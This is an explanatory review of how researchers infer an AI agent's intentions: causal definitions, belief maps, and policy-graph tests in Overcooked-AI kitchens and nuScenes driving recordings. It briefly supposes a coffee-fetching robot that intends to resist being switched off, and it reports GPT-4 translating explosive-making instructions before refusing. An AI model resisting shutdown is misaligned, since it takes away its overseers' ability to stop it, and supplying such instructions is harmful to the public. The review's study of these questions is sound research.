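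Cano Córdoba and colleagues designed the quotient for investigations after an accident, but someone with the policy and the model could also calculate it before the robot moves, because the formula doesn't require the outcome to have happened. An outside observer could estimate P(s) from a policy graph, but P_min, like the potential intention, would be harder to estimate.

The quotient can miss a determined agent who has little chance of success. If a thief's best plan has a 2 per cent chance of working and he follows it perfectly, his quotient is 1. But his scope of agency is only 0.02, which is below any sensible threshold for influence, so the method would give no verdict.

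The quotient can distinguish outcomes an agent intends from outcomes that are merely easy to reach but, like the intention value, it cannot distinguish intended outcomes from side effects. If the parcel robot always takes the corridor, its quotient for switching on the lights there is 1, whether or not it intends to switch them on.

### A causal definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention by the agent's reasons for choosing an action. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. But he would still want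 to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

The formal version uses a causal model of how the agent's decision affects outcomes, and how those outcomes affect its utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent. In simplified form, an agent that follows policy π intends an outcome if there is an alternative policy π' such that:

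Expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π' with the outcome fixed as π would have caused it

Suppose the parcel robot gets 10 points for a delivery, loses 1 for driving down the corridor, and gets 0 for parking at the dock. Taking the corridor is then worth 9. If the parcel were certain to arrive anyway, parking would be worth 10, more than taking the corridor, so the robot intends to deliver it. Parking would still be worth 0 if the lights were certain to come on anyway, so the robot does not intend to switch them on.

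Sometimes no single outcome explains a choice. Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and pay less tax, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good if it also produced them. For Alice, this set leaves out the newsletter she also receives from the charity.

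An agent can intend an outcome as a means to an end. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee intends to acquire the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. But an agent cannot intend an outcome it believes it has no influence over. If a clerk takes every parcel whatever a delivery robot does, and the robot's model of the world includes this fact, the robot does not intend the delivery. An agent can intend an unlikely outcome, so a thief with a 2 per cent chance of success can still intend to rob a bank.

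An observer usually cannot inspect an agent's beliefs or utility, so the researchers also propose a behavioural test. The observer changes the environment to guarantee the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was intended. The researchers prove that this test agrees with the definition based on reasons if the agent chooses the best policy after every possible change and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

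For example, a city council could fully charge the delivery robot's battery just before the corner. If the robot then no longer turned right, this would be evidence that it had been turning to recharge. The council could use this finding to explain later turns in advance. This test fixes the outcome and checks whether the action changes, whereas CEMA, the simulation method for explaining driving decisions, varies the action and compares the outcomes.

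The full version of *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies the test to agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put a coin directly in front of this agent, it still carried on to the end, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course.

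If an observer had recorded the first agent only in ordinary levels, a policy graph would have given reaching the end and collecting the coin almost the same intention value, because the two always happened together. To distinguish the two goals, the observer needs a situation in which the agent can achieve one without the other, since more recordings of ordinary levels would not help.

The behavioural test can also mislead. GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A simple reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it stopped once his knowledge was guaranteed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* notes that the model may instead not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have made avoiding harm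 a higher priority. An observer therefore has to choose changes that guarantee the outcome without giving the agent new information or new priorities.

### Why learned values do not reveal intended outcomes

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) contains a proof that seems to rule out inferring an agent's intentions from outside when the agent learns to estimate Q-values by trial and error. A Q-value is the total reward an agent expects if it takes a certain action in a certain state and acts as well as it can afterwards.

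Suppose an agent makes two moves, each either up or down. It earns 2 points for moving in the same direction twice and 1 point for a mixed pair. After training, the Q-value of either first move is 2, whether the agent expects to go up twice or down twice. A method that receives only this value therefore cannot reliably recover which outcome the agent expects.

The proof rules out inferring an agent's intended outcome from such values alone, or from the behaviour of other agents with similar values. But an observer who records what happens after each action has more information. If one agent goes up twice in each of 100 runs, a policy graph gives a probability of 1 for reaching the upper end. If the agent breaks ties at random, the graph gives about 0.5 for each end, which is also a correct forecast.

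Someone with a map and every Q-value could work out where the agent will go in this example without recordings. After the agent moved up, its Q-values for the second move would be 2 for up and 1 for down, so this person could predict that it would go up again. The paper's conclusion that no post hoc method could generate such explanations is therefore too broad if an explanation only has to describe where the agent will go.

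Yau and colleagues, however, use "intended outcome" to mean the future states that contributed to the agent's Q-values during training, which may differ from what the agent goes on to do. In one experiment, an agent learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of past hands. It expected to go over 21 too often if it took another card, so it stopped early. Recordings would show it stopping but not the losses it expected, because it avoided the action it thought would lead to them.

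Their solution is to record these expectations while the agent learns. The agent keeps a belief map, H, which contains the number of times it expects to take each action in each state. Whenever it updates a Q-value, it updates the map in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1(s, a) + γ × H(s', a') − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current state and action, s' is the next state, and a' is the action with the highest Q-value there. The learning rate α controls the size of each update, and the discount γ gives later visits less weight.

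In the example with two moves, the map for going up first contains one move up from the start, worth 0 points, and one from the upper position, worth 2. Multiplying the visits by their rewards and adding the results gives the Q-value of 2. The map for going down first gives the same total from different states, so the maps show a difference that the Q-values do not. Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the Q-values always agree in this way if the agent stores both in tables that start at zero. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, although Yau and colleagues got useful results in experiments with them.

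Yau and colleagues use "intention" differently from Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, who use it for a desire that the agent will probably fulfil. A policy graph estimates what the agent will bring about, while a belief map records what the agent learned to expect. The proof does not invalidate the policy graph's forecasts, but those forecasts cannot replace the belief map. The woman on the kerb needs the forecast, while an engineer investigating why the blackjack agent plays badly needs to know what it expected.

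An observer's choice of method depends on what she has access to, what she is prepared to assume and when she needs the answer.

| Method | Access needed | Rationality assumed | Source of candidate goals | Several goals at once | Use before the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | Some observed actions, and a model of the environment | Better actions are more likely | The observer's list | Goals compete, unless she lists a combination as one goal | Yes, after earlier actions have given some evidence |
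| Goal recognition as planning | Some observed actions, a planner and the cost of each action | Cheaper plans are more likely | The observer's list | Goals compete, unless she lists a combination as one goal | Yes, if the planner is fast enough |
| Weight of evidence | A goal recogniser's probabilities, and a planner for "why not" questions | The same as the recogniser | The recogniser's list | Compares goals in pairs | Explains a predicted goal by citing actions already taken |
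| Intention quotient | The agent's policy and a full model of the environment | None for the calculation, but a verdict of intention requires near-best pursuit of the outcome | The investigator names an outcome | Scores each outcome separately | Possible, though designed for use after harm |
| Causal definition, behavioural test | The ability to change the environment and observe the agent's response | The agent responds in the best way to every change | The observer chooses which outcomes to guarantee | Can find several outcomes that jointly explain a choice | Yes, if the observer has run the tests beforehand |
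| Belief map | The agent's training process | None, but the agent must learn Q-values | No list needed, because the map covers all expected states | Shows all expected states without separating goals | Yes |
| Intention-aware policy graph | Many recorded states and actions | None | The observer's proposed desires | Scores each desire separately, and several can reach the threshold | Yes |

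## Tests on agents in a simulated kitchen

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested intention-aware policy graphs in Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks make as much soup as they can in a limited time. The environment comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). The researchers described their experiments in a 2024 preprint and a shorter 2025 conference paper.

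### Five kitchens and three pairs of cooks

Each kitchen is a grid of tiles. At every step, an agent can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. To make soup, the agents put three onions into a pot, wait 20 steps, scoop the soup into a dish and take it to the serving area. Both agents score when either delivers a soup.

The researchers tested three pairs of agents in each kitchen. The first pair learned together from scratch by reinforcement learning. In the second pair, one agent, the imitator, learned only from recordings of people playing. Its partner then learned to work with it by reinforcement learning. The third pair, a baseline, combined the second member of the first pair with an agent that acted at random.

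Both papers give the random agent a 20 per cent probability of taking each action, although there are six actions. The agent's measured uncertainty of about 2.57 bits suggests that it chose among all six with equal probability, which would give 2.58 bits.

The table shows each pair's average score. "Random" in a kitchen's name is only a label.

| Kitchen | Layout | First pair | Imitator and partner | Random agent and trained partner |
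|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A cramped room with one pot, where the agents get in each other's way | 388 | 251 | 22 |
| Random 1 | Narrow corridors, where the agents can block each other | 266 | 187 | 37 |
| Random 3 | Narrow corridors around a long counter, over which the agents can pass onions | 63 | 82 | 0.5 |
| Unident_s | Two separate areas, each better suited to a different task | 758 | 102 | 4 |
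| Random 0 | Two separate areas, where one agent must pass onions and dishes to the other | 395 | 108 | 8 |

A pair's score may not reveal that one of its agents is useless. In Unident_s, the imitator did all the work, and its partner was never in a position to put an onion in a pot or serve soup. The researchers concluded that the partner acted at random because its training had failed. But its actions were more predictable than the random agent's, with an uncertainty of 1.86 bits, so it had learned some habits, though none that helped make soup.

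### The states and desires

For each agent, the researchers built policy graphs from 1,500 rounds of up to 400 steps, using four discretisers. The simplest leaves out the agent's partner. The second adds what the partner is holding, the third adds the direction in which the partner is standing, and the fourth adds both.

The researchers guessed that the agents had three kinds of desire, which an agent fulfils by interacting in the right situation:

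- **To serve:** the agent is holding soup and facing the serving area.
- **To start cooking:** it is holding an onion and facing an empty pot.
- **To cook:** it is holding an onion and facing a pot that contains some onions but is not full.

In kitchens with two pots, the last two desires apply to each pot separately, which makes five desires in total.

The researchers also compared the agents with substitutes that chose actions using the frequencies in each graph. In Random 0, the imitator's partner averaged 107.99 points. With both discretisers that left out where the imitator was standing, the substitutes apparently scored nothing, since their reported difference from the original was −107.99. With discretisers that included the imitator's direction, the substitutes scored about as well as the original or slightly better.

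This reading assumes that a negative difference means the substitute did worse. The preprint's formula has the opposite sign, but if the researchers had followed it, both substitutes would have scored exactly twice what the original did, which is hard to believe.

### Results with a threshold of 0.5

The best result came from the first trained agent in Random 0, which was on the side with the pots and the serving area. With the simplest discretiser and a commitment threshold of 0.5, it had an attributed intention 77 per cent of the time, and the expected intention probability was 91 per cent. So in about 70 of every 100 moments, an observer would attribute an intention that the agent should go on to fulfil. In about 7 she would attribute one it should fail to fulfil, and in the other 23 she could not say what it intended. The substitute built from this graph scored only about 5 per cent less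 than the original, which suggests that the graph captured most of what mattered to the agent's score.

The agent's partner on the other side of the counter had no attributed intentions because it could not reach a pot or the serving area, and so could never fulfil any of the five desires. Its help was still necessary to make soup. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding desires such as putting an onion or a plate on the counter.

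In Simple, one agent in each trained pair specialised in cooking and the other in serving, probably because two cooks would have collided. The serving agents had an attributed intention only about 15 per cent of the time, though the expected intention probability was very high. The researchers say this is because these agents spent most of their time apparently idle.

Idleness alone should not produce such a low intention value, because the value has no time limit. An agent that will nearly always serve another soup before the round ends should have a value close to 1 even while it is waiting.

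The calculation's cutoff, which usually discards paths with a probability of 0.0001 or less, probably explains the difference. The first trained agent's graph for Simple has an average uncertainty of 2.13 bits per step, so a typical path reaches the cutoff after about seven steps. In Random 0, the average is 1.54 bits and a typical path reaches it after about nine. Soup needs 20 steps to cook, so an agent waiting beside a pot would often be too many steps away from serving for the calculation to attribute an intention to it.

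The cutoff therefore acts as an unintended time limit that gives predictable agents more steps than erratic ones. This may explain part of the gap between 77 and 15 per cent. Neither paper reports results for other cutoffs.

The cutoff may also help explain why the imitator's partner had an intention value of only 0.505 for serving when the partner stood in front of finished soup with a dish. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that the imitator was standing near the plates and often picked one up, after which it could do nothing but serve. About half the time, the partner therefore gave up and let the imitator take the soup. This explains the partner's chance of serving that soup, but under the definition, any soup the partner serves later also counts.

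Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also report that the random agent's attributed intentions had a high expected probability of being fulfilled, but the agent had such intentions less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

Chance may have raised this figure, and so may states from which even random actions eventually fulfil a desire. Suppose the random agent was holding an onion in front of a pot, in a state that occurred only once in the recordings, and happened to interact with the pot. The graph would give that state an intention value of 1, although the agent had only a one in six chance of choosing that action. A few hundred such moments among up to 600,000 would be enough to produce the reported result.

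### Changing the threshold

The researchers varied the threshold and plotted interpretability against reliability. A purposeful agent keeps a large share of its attributed intentions even at a high threshold, whereas the random agent has almost none at thresholds that give reliable explanations. The conference paper uses the area under this curve as a single measure of how explainable an agent is.

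The preprint also compares the curves of the four discretisers for the imitator's partner. In Simple, the two that left out the imitator's location did slightly better. In Random 1, including what the imitator was holding helped, especially at high thresholds.

In Random 0, the four curves were almost the same, which surprised the researchers because the substitutes had performed so differently. From the curves alone, an observer would have had no reason to reject the two graphs whose substitutes apparently scored nothing. High interpretability and reliability therefore do not show that a graph reproduces the agent's behaviour.

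### One run in Random 0

The researchers tried their revision procedure on a run from the preprint, which plots the five intention values of the imitator's partner at every step. The plot showed three problem stretches, but the researchers had to look at the game itself to explain them.

| Steps | What the plot showed | What the researchers concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 70 | The agent had intentions to add an onion to each of two pots, but used only one | It was choosing between the pots at random |
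| 200 to 280 | The agent had no attributed intention | Both pots held finished soup, and the imitator was not passing it a plate |
| 300 to the end | The agent's behaviour did not fit its attributed intentions, and it reached a state missing from the graph | It was holding soup beside the serving area, but an onion on the counter had confused it |

The first diagnosis is open to doubt. The agent's routes to the two pots differed only in whether it moved up or right just before interacting, and the researchers found no consistent order in its choices. But the discretiser treats pots with one and two onions as the same, so an agent that always topped up the fuller pot would appear to choose at random. The researchers could have checked this by counting the onions in the full recordings.

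The second diagnosis is the most secure because anyone watching the run could see the full pots and the missing plate. The researchers used the plot to identify the 80 steps that needed explaining, and found the cause in the imitator's behaviour. The conference paper reports that this problem was common in Random 0, where the imitator's partner spent 80 per cent of its time waiting for onions. The partner's low interpretability therefore mostly reflects the imitator's failings.

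The plot supports only one part of the researchers' account of the last stretch, that the state was new. The imitator had been filling the counter with onions during the earlier wait, which probably led to this situation. The researchers guessed that the agent wanted to keep the counter clear, but they did not test this.

### Differences between the two papers

The conference paper keeps the definitions and the main argument, but presents less evidence.

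| | 2024 preprint | 2025 conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchens | Five | Simple and Random 0 |
| Agents | 20 trained agents, plus the random agent | Eight trained agents, plus the random agent |
| Discretisers | Four | One, which includes what the partner is holding and where it is |
| Comparison with substitute agents | Yes | No |
| Results at a threshold of 0.5 | Charts, with the main percentages stated | Charts only |
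| Run in Random 0 | Diagnosis of three problem stretches | A plot showing when intentions appear |
| Procedure for revising the graph | Yes | No |

The figures of 77 and 91 per cent therefore come from the preprint alone. Both papers report the same average scores for the two kitchens they have in common. The conference paper adds that the researchers stopped training before the agents reached their best performance, and presents this as evidence that the method works on agents that sometimes behave irrationally.

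In the conference paper's run, the imitator's partner has no attributed intention for periods, then its intention values rise suddenly when the imitator passes it something. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that the intention values predict behaviour "at a distance", but neither paper measures how many steps of warning they give. The amount of warning matters for proactive explanations, because a cook who learns that her partner is about to cross the kitchen with hot soup needs time to move.

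### What the simulator could have tested

A simulator records every state exactly and lets researchers run the same agent repeatedly. Tormos and colleagues used this in a public demonstration that displayed agents' policy graphs next to their Overcooked-AI games and ran substitute agents built from those graphs. Their software is publicly available, so other researchers can repeat this kind of analysis.

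A simulator also allows experiments that would be difficult in a real kitchen. To test the diagnosis of the final stretch, the researchers could have started the agent beside the serving area with soup in its hands, once with an onion on the counter and once without. If the agent served the soup only when the counter was clear, that would have been good evidence that the onion was the problem.

The researchers also did not report how often agents fulfilled their attributed intentions in withheld rounds, so the forecasts remain unchecked. They ran 500 rounds per agent to measure its score, and a similar set kept separate from the graph would have been enough for this check. It could also have shown whether the random agent's high reliability was due to chance.

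No one received the explanations. A person playing alongside the imitator's partner might have coordinated better if she had known its intentions, or she might have found the forecasts distracting or too late to use.

The kitchens were also unusually easy to describe. A few variables covered the pots, the items and the other agent, and the rules of the game made it obvious which goals to propose. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that suitable states are harder to find when an agent works from images, as a robot with a camera does.

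## Tests on recorded city driving

City streets are harder to describe than a kitchen with two cooks, and researchers can't reset them to repeat an experiment. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* tested the method on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. The researchers used 830 scenes of about 20 seconds each, with about 40 frames per scene, half a second apart. In total, the study covers about 33,000 frames, or about four and a half hours of driving.

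### Who drove the car

Expert drivers drove the cars in these recordings "non-autonomously", as Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) explain in *nuScenes Revisited*. Two of that paper's authors had also worked on the original collection. The researchers nevertheless describe the car as an autonomous vehicle. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the collection, also describes an autonomous vehicle approved for public roads.

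The policy graph therefore describes human drivers. It can show whether the method finds patterns in real traffic, but not how well the method would explain a self-driving system, which might brake or swerve for reasons no human driver has. The graph also combines the habits of different drivers. If one driver always brakes in a certain state and another never does, the graph looks the same as if both braked half the time.

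A researcher could ask human drivers to say aloud what they were about to do, then compare their answers with the intentions the graph attributes to them. This would be a useful check, but the nuScenes recordings contain no such commentary.

### Describing a drive

Only 830 of the full collection's 1,000 scenes were usable, according to Montese's (2024) master's thesis, *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving*. Of the rest, 150 had no public annotations because the organisers reserve them for a competition, 15 lacked data from the car's internal systems, such as its steering angle, and five had incorrect positions.

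The discretiser describes each frame by eleven features:

- **The car:** its speed, its steering, its position relative to the lane lines, its progress along the lane, and what it will do at the next intersection.
- **The road ahead:** whether there is a stop or yield area, a crosswalk, or a traffic light facing the car.
- **Other road users and obstacles:** whether there are pedestrians, people on two-wheeled vehicles, or other relevant objects ahead.

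These features have 122,880 possible combinations, almost four times the number of frames. Many combinations never occur in practice, but an observer should still expect to see some states only a few times.

The researchers describe the feature for the next intersection as the car's intended course. A pedestrian would know that course only if the driver signalled or the car shared its route, so a graph that relies on this feature may predict turns better than she could.

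The recordings had no action labels, so the researchers used thresholds for speed, acceleration and steering to sort the driving into manoeuvres such as braking, turning left, and turning right while accelerating. They then proposed a group of safe desires, including keeping to a lane, turning, changing lanes, and braking or stopping for pedestrians, traffic lights and stop signs. A second group covers unsafe desires, including accelerating at high speed with a cyclist ahead and failing to brake near a stop sign. They left out destinations because the scenes were too short.

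### Safe and unsafe intentions

With a commitment threshold of 0.5, the researchers obtained these results:

| Desire | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |
| Braking or stopping for pedestrians at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |

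The overall figures are close to the best result in the kitchens, but some of the desires are very easy to fulfil. Going straight, accelerating and braking all count as lane keeping if the car is moving forward in its lane and is not about to turn. A forecast of lane keeping will therefore usually be correct, but a cyclist behind the car can't learn from it whether the driver is about to brake.

The unsafe desires also cover a lot of ordinary driving. The observer attributes a safe intention 75.4 per cent of the time, an unsafe one 6.2 per cent of the time, and at least one of the two 75.7 per cent of the time. She must therefore attribute both at once about 5.9 per cent of the time, so about 95 per cent of the moments with an unsafe intention also have a safe one. For example, a driver who goes straight past someone standing beside a parked van can fulfil both the desire to keep to the lane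 and the desire to ignore pedestrians.

The stop-sign desires have a similar problem. Whenever the car is moving near a stop sign with no relevant traffic light, braking fulfils the desire to approach the sign properly, and not braking fulfils the desire to ignore it. A driver who coasts towards a sign for two seconds and then brakes to a complete stop obeys the law, but fulfils the desire to ignore the sign while coasting. The 3.2 per cent therefore does not estimate how often drivers ran stop signs. Measuring that would require a predicate for whether the car had stopped before passing the sign.

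The intention to let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk appears in only about 330 frames, less than three minutes of driving. The researchers suggest that drivers may have steered around pedestrians, ignored people in other lanes, or followed directions from police officers or construction workers, which could explain why the expected fulfilment was not higher. They consider it unlikely that a driver hit anyone.

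The 83.6 per cent is the graph's estimate, not a count of how often drivers stopped. The researchers also report 83.6 per cent for traffic lights and stop signs, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The intention values again have no time limit, but one would be easy to add here because the frames are evenly spaced. An observer could calculate the probability that the driver will brake within six steps, or three seconds, which would be much more useful to a pedestrian about to cross. A car travelling at the recordings' average speed of 16 kilometres per hour covers about 13 metres in that time.

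### Traffic lights without colours

The nuScenes map shows where the traffic lights are and which way they face, but not their colour, so the researchers treated every light as red. A driver who goes through a green light therefore counts as failing to fulfil the desire to brake or stop, and looks the same in the graph as one who runs a red light.

If a driver always brakes at red and never at green, and half the lights she meets are red, an observer who doesn't know a light's colour would give her a 50 per cent chance of braking. Knowing the colour would change the forecast to 100 per cent at red and 0 at green. Fong and colleagues describe a later dataset, OpenLane-V2, that adds the status of traffic lights to nuScenes, so researchers could now repeat the analysis with this information.

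The researchers built separate graphs for day and night and found an odd difference in the results for stop signs. Using the daytime graph, they attributed to the car an intention to approach a stop sign 2.6 per cent of the time and to ignore one 3.6 per cent of the time. At night, both figures were zero. Rain made little difference. The researchers suggest three possible explanations for the night result, which are limitations in the car's visual system, errors in the annotations, or night scenes recorded in areas without stop signs.

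Under the definitions of the two desires, the probabilities of braking and not braking add up to 1 in any state where the car is moving near a stop sign with no relevant traffic light. At least one is therefore 0.5 or higher, which is enough to attribute an intention. Neither intention appears in the night graph, so the graph presumably contains no such states.

The simplest explanation for this is that the night drives did not pass any stop signs. That would not be very surprising, because Caesar and colleagues report that only 11.6 per cent of the annotated frames in the full collection come from night-time. A researcher could check by plotting the night routes on the map. The car's vision cannot be the cause, because a person was driving and Montese took the stop signs from the map. Errors in the map could be the cause only if they affected the roads in the night scenes.

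### A near-collision in scene 1084

In scene 1084, the car joins a main road and starts moving into the middle-left lane. As it finishes the lane change, another vehicle cuts in from the far-left lane without signalling. The car's driver brakes almost to a halt, the other vehicle slows down and waits, and the driver then completes the change.

The researchers asked what the car intended, and how it would do it, at two points three seconds apart.

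| | State 14 | State 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | High speed, with at least one object ahead | Low speed, over a lane line, with at least one object ahead |
| Attributed intention | Keep to the lane (0.993) | Change lane to the right (0.589) |
| Plan | Brake, accelerate or go straight | Accelerate while steering right, reaching an intention value of 1.0 |
| What the driver did | Slowed almost to a halt within three seconds | Braked, then finished moving to the left |

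Suppose a motorcyclist is following close behind the car at state 20 and hears that it is about to accelerate and move to the right. She expects the lane ahead to clear, so she keeps her speed, but the car brakes. Without the forecast, she might have been watching its brake lights.

She might also mistake the plan's final value of 1.0 for its chance of working as described, which would have been at most one in five even if the driver had been certain to accelerate and steer right. In the "why" answer, calculated by the method of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, that action has a 0.2 chance of raising the intention value, by 0.411.

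The action probably didn't bring the lane change closer on average, because the algorithm reports a chance of improvement when it finds no average increase. If so, the intention value averaged at most 0.49, below the threshold, in the other four-fifths of cases ((0.589 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8). The probability of 0.2 could also come from as few as five recorded examples.

The researchers then asked why the driver would brake at state 20. The answer was that braking had a 0.2 chance of raising the intention value for a lane change to the left by 0.008. They recognised this as a very weak reason and concluded that the driver was probably pursuing a desire they had not included, such as avoiding an obstacle.

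The weak answer is a useful clue for someone studying the scene afterwards, but the motorcyclist would have heard only what the car intended to do and how. An observer could look for such clues in advance by asking "why" about every action drivers often take in the current state. If she finds no good reason for a common action, an important desire may be missing, and she should be cautious about forecasting.

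Adding a desire to avoid collisions would not be enough, because the discretiser records that there is a relevant object ahead but not how far away it is or whether it is moving into the car's lane. A driver who braked gently behind slow traffic could therefore fulfil the same desire as one who narrowly avoided a crash. The observer would also need a predicate for a vehicle cutting in. Montese's thesis included obstacle-avoidance desires, but the later study left such additions to future work.

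The forecast of a lane change to the right may also reflect how the researchers defined that desire. A driver who crosses a line to the left has to steer right to straighten the car. If the car is still over the line at that point, this counts as fulfilling the desire to change lane to the right. The researchers suggest that the value rose in response to the other vehicle, which they could test by checking whether it also rises during ordinary lane changes to the left.

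The forecast at state 14 may also have been wrong because of an error in the map. When the researchers compared the graph with the scene, they noticed that the car began moving left earlier than its intention values indicated, and found that part of a lane divider was missing from the map. The discretiser may have classified the start of the lane change as lane keeping. Someone relying on the forecast at the time would have had no reason to doubt a value of 0.993.

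### What recordings can and cannot show

Recorded driving contains events that a simulator's designer might not think of, such as a driver cutting in and then changing his mind. A researcher could also use it to check forecasts on scenes that were not used to build the graph, but the study does not report such a test. In her thesis, Montese calls policy graphs with intentions "proactive" in the sense that they explain longer-term goals, whether the explanation comes before or after the action.

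For such a test, the researcher should withhold whole drives. Caesar and colleagues cut their 1,000 scenes from 84 longer recordings, so two scenes may have the same driver, street and weather. If one were in the graph and the other in the test, the forecasts could look more accurate than they would be on a new drive.

Recordings cannot show what would have happened if the driver in scene 1084 had accelerated. The graph only shows what followed when drivers accelerated in situations with the same description, and in those situations there may have been nobody cutting in. Researchers also cannot test the graph by having a substitute driver follow it, as in the kitchens, because the other cars in a recording do not react.

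The percentages also do not describe ordinary driving, because Caesar and colleagues chose scenes they considered interesting, including busy intersections, jaywalkers and construction sites. Even if every intention labelled unsafe were truly unsafe, 6.2 per cent would not estimate how often people drive dangerously in Boston or Singapore.

### Competing intentions

Montese, Giménez Ábalos and colleagues also applied the method to real driving scenes in a companion paper, *Intention-aware policy graphs for explainable autonomous driving*, which they presented at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in June 2025. All four authors also worked on the 830-scene study, so the paper is not independent confirmation.

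Scene 1084 closely resembles the example in Montese's doctoral research in which a car puts safety ahead of a lane change. A policy graph with a collision-avoidance desire could list both intentions, but the motorcyclist needs to know which one the car will act on.

An observer could look for evidence in moments when the two intentions conflict because braking makes a collision less likely but delays the lane change. If drivers braked in 45 of 50 such moments, she could predict braking with some confidence. To conclude that they put safety first, she would also have to check, for instance using the potential intention, that they could still have changed lanes.

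Such conflicts may be rare in 830 short scenes, so her estimate could be very uncertain. Montese notes that priorities can also depend on the situation, so a driver in a hurry might accept a gap they would normally refuse. Separating these cases would leave even fewer examples of each.

Definitions that consider one goal at a time also handle compromises poorly. A driver who slows down a little but continues the lane change may be maximising neither her safety nor her chance of changing lanes. By the strict standard in *Towards Responsible AI*, she would show no evidence of intending either, although she is plainly trying to achieve both.

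## Agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions

Engineers write the goals of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent into its program, so anyone with access to the program can read them directly and see which conditions led to each action.

### The execution cycle

Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, use a small language whose programs are ordered lists of plans. Each plan has conditions, changes to the agent's beliefs and usually an action. In one example, a Mars rover has to drive to a waypoint, then to a second location, and drill for a sample there.

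| Plan | Conditions | Action | Changes to beliefs and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has received a request for a sample | None | Deletes the request and adds the goal of reaching the location |
| 2 | The terrain is safe, it is at the start, and it has the goal of reaching the location | Drive to the waypoint | It is now at the waypoint |
| 3 | The terrain is safe, it is at the waypoint, and it has the goal of reaching the location | Drive to the location | It is now at the location, and its goal is to take a sample |
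| 4 | It is at the location and has the goal of taking a sample | Drill | Deletes the goal |

The rover repeats a cycle of three steps. It first updates its beliefs from its sensor readings. It then selects the first plan in the list whose conditions all match its beliefs, if there is one. Finally, it makes the changes the plan specifies and performs the plan's action.

Suppose a request arrives while the rover is at the start, on safe terrain. In the first cycle, it follows plan 1 and adopts the goal. In the second cycle, it follows plan 2 and drives to the waypoint. At the beginning of the third cycle, its sensors report that the terrain is no longer safe. Plan 3 doesn't qualify, so the rover stays at the waypoint. It keeps the goal and will drive on if the terrain becomes safe again.

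Larger BDI languages store intentions separately. In AgentSpeak, for example, an intention is a stack of partly completed plans. If a delivery robot stopped to recharge on its way to a house, it could put its recharging plan on top of its delivery plan and return to the delivery when the battery was full.

Someone with the rover's program can explain the drive to the waypoint just by reading out the conditions of plan 2. These are the conditions the program checked, so she doesn't need recordings of earlier trips or a list of suspected desires.

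The rover's beliefs may still be false. Plan 2 adds the belief that the rover is at the waypoint whether or not it gets there. If its wheels spin in sand and its sensors don't correct the belief, the rover will explain its next move partly by saying that it is at the waypoint. That explanation would accurately report the belief the program used, even though the rover is somewhere else.

### Explaining a choice by what the agent prefers

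A plan's conditions explain why the agent could follow it, but not why the agent chose it over another plan whose conditions were also met. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues therefore add "valuings" to their explanations in *Why Bad Coffee?*. This is Malle's term for reasons that express a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome.

In their example, Jo, an academic, wants coffee while visiting another university. A goal tree represents his options, with the goal at the top, the ways of achieving it below and the individual actions at the bottom.

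| Option | Condition | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Bad | None |
| Ann's office | Ann is in | Good | None |
| Coffee shop | Jo has money | Very good | High |

Each option also has a distance from wherever Jo is. He cares most about quality, then cost, then distance.

Suppose Ann is out, a staff card is available and Jo goes to the shop. To explain why, an algorithm finds the point in the tree where he chose between options and collects three things:

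- **What made his choice possible:** he had money.
- **What ruled out other options:** Ann was not in her office.
- **Why he preferred it to the options that remained:** the shop's coffee is better than the kitchen's.

If Ann had been in, the second reason would not apply, and the third would also have to justify preferring the shop to her office.

The algorithm can add Jo's desire in its most specific form, which is to get coffee from the shop rather than just to get coffee. It can also add a link to a later action, for example that he paid in order to collect his coffee. If he had first walked to Ann's office and found that she had left for a meeting, the algorithm would include that failed attempt too.

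An observer with a policy graph could discover that walking to the shop makes Jo more likely to get coffee. But she would not find out that Ann's absence mattered unless she had thought to include a predicate for it. The goal tree already contains this condition because one of Jo's plans depends on it.

A true explanation can still leave out something important. In one variation, quality and cost matter equally to Jo, and the shop is nearby. The algorithm's explanation is that the shop has better coffee and is closer than the other two options. It omits that the shop is the only option that charges, which anyone paying for Jo's coffee would want to know.

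### Finding where two accounts diverge

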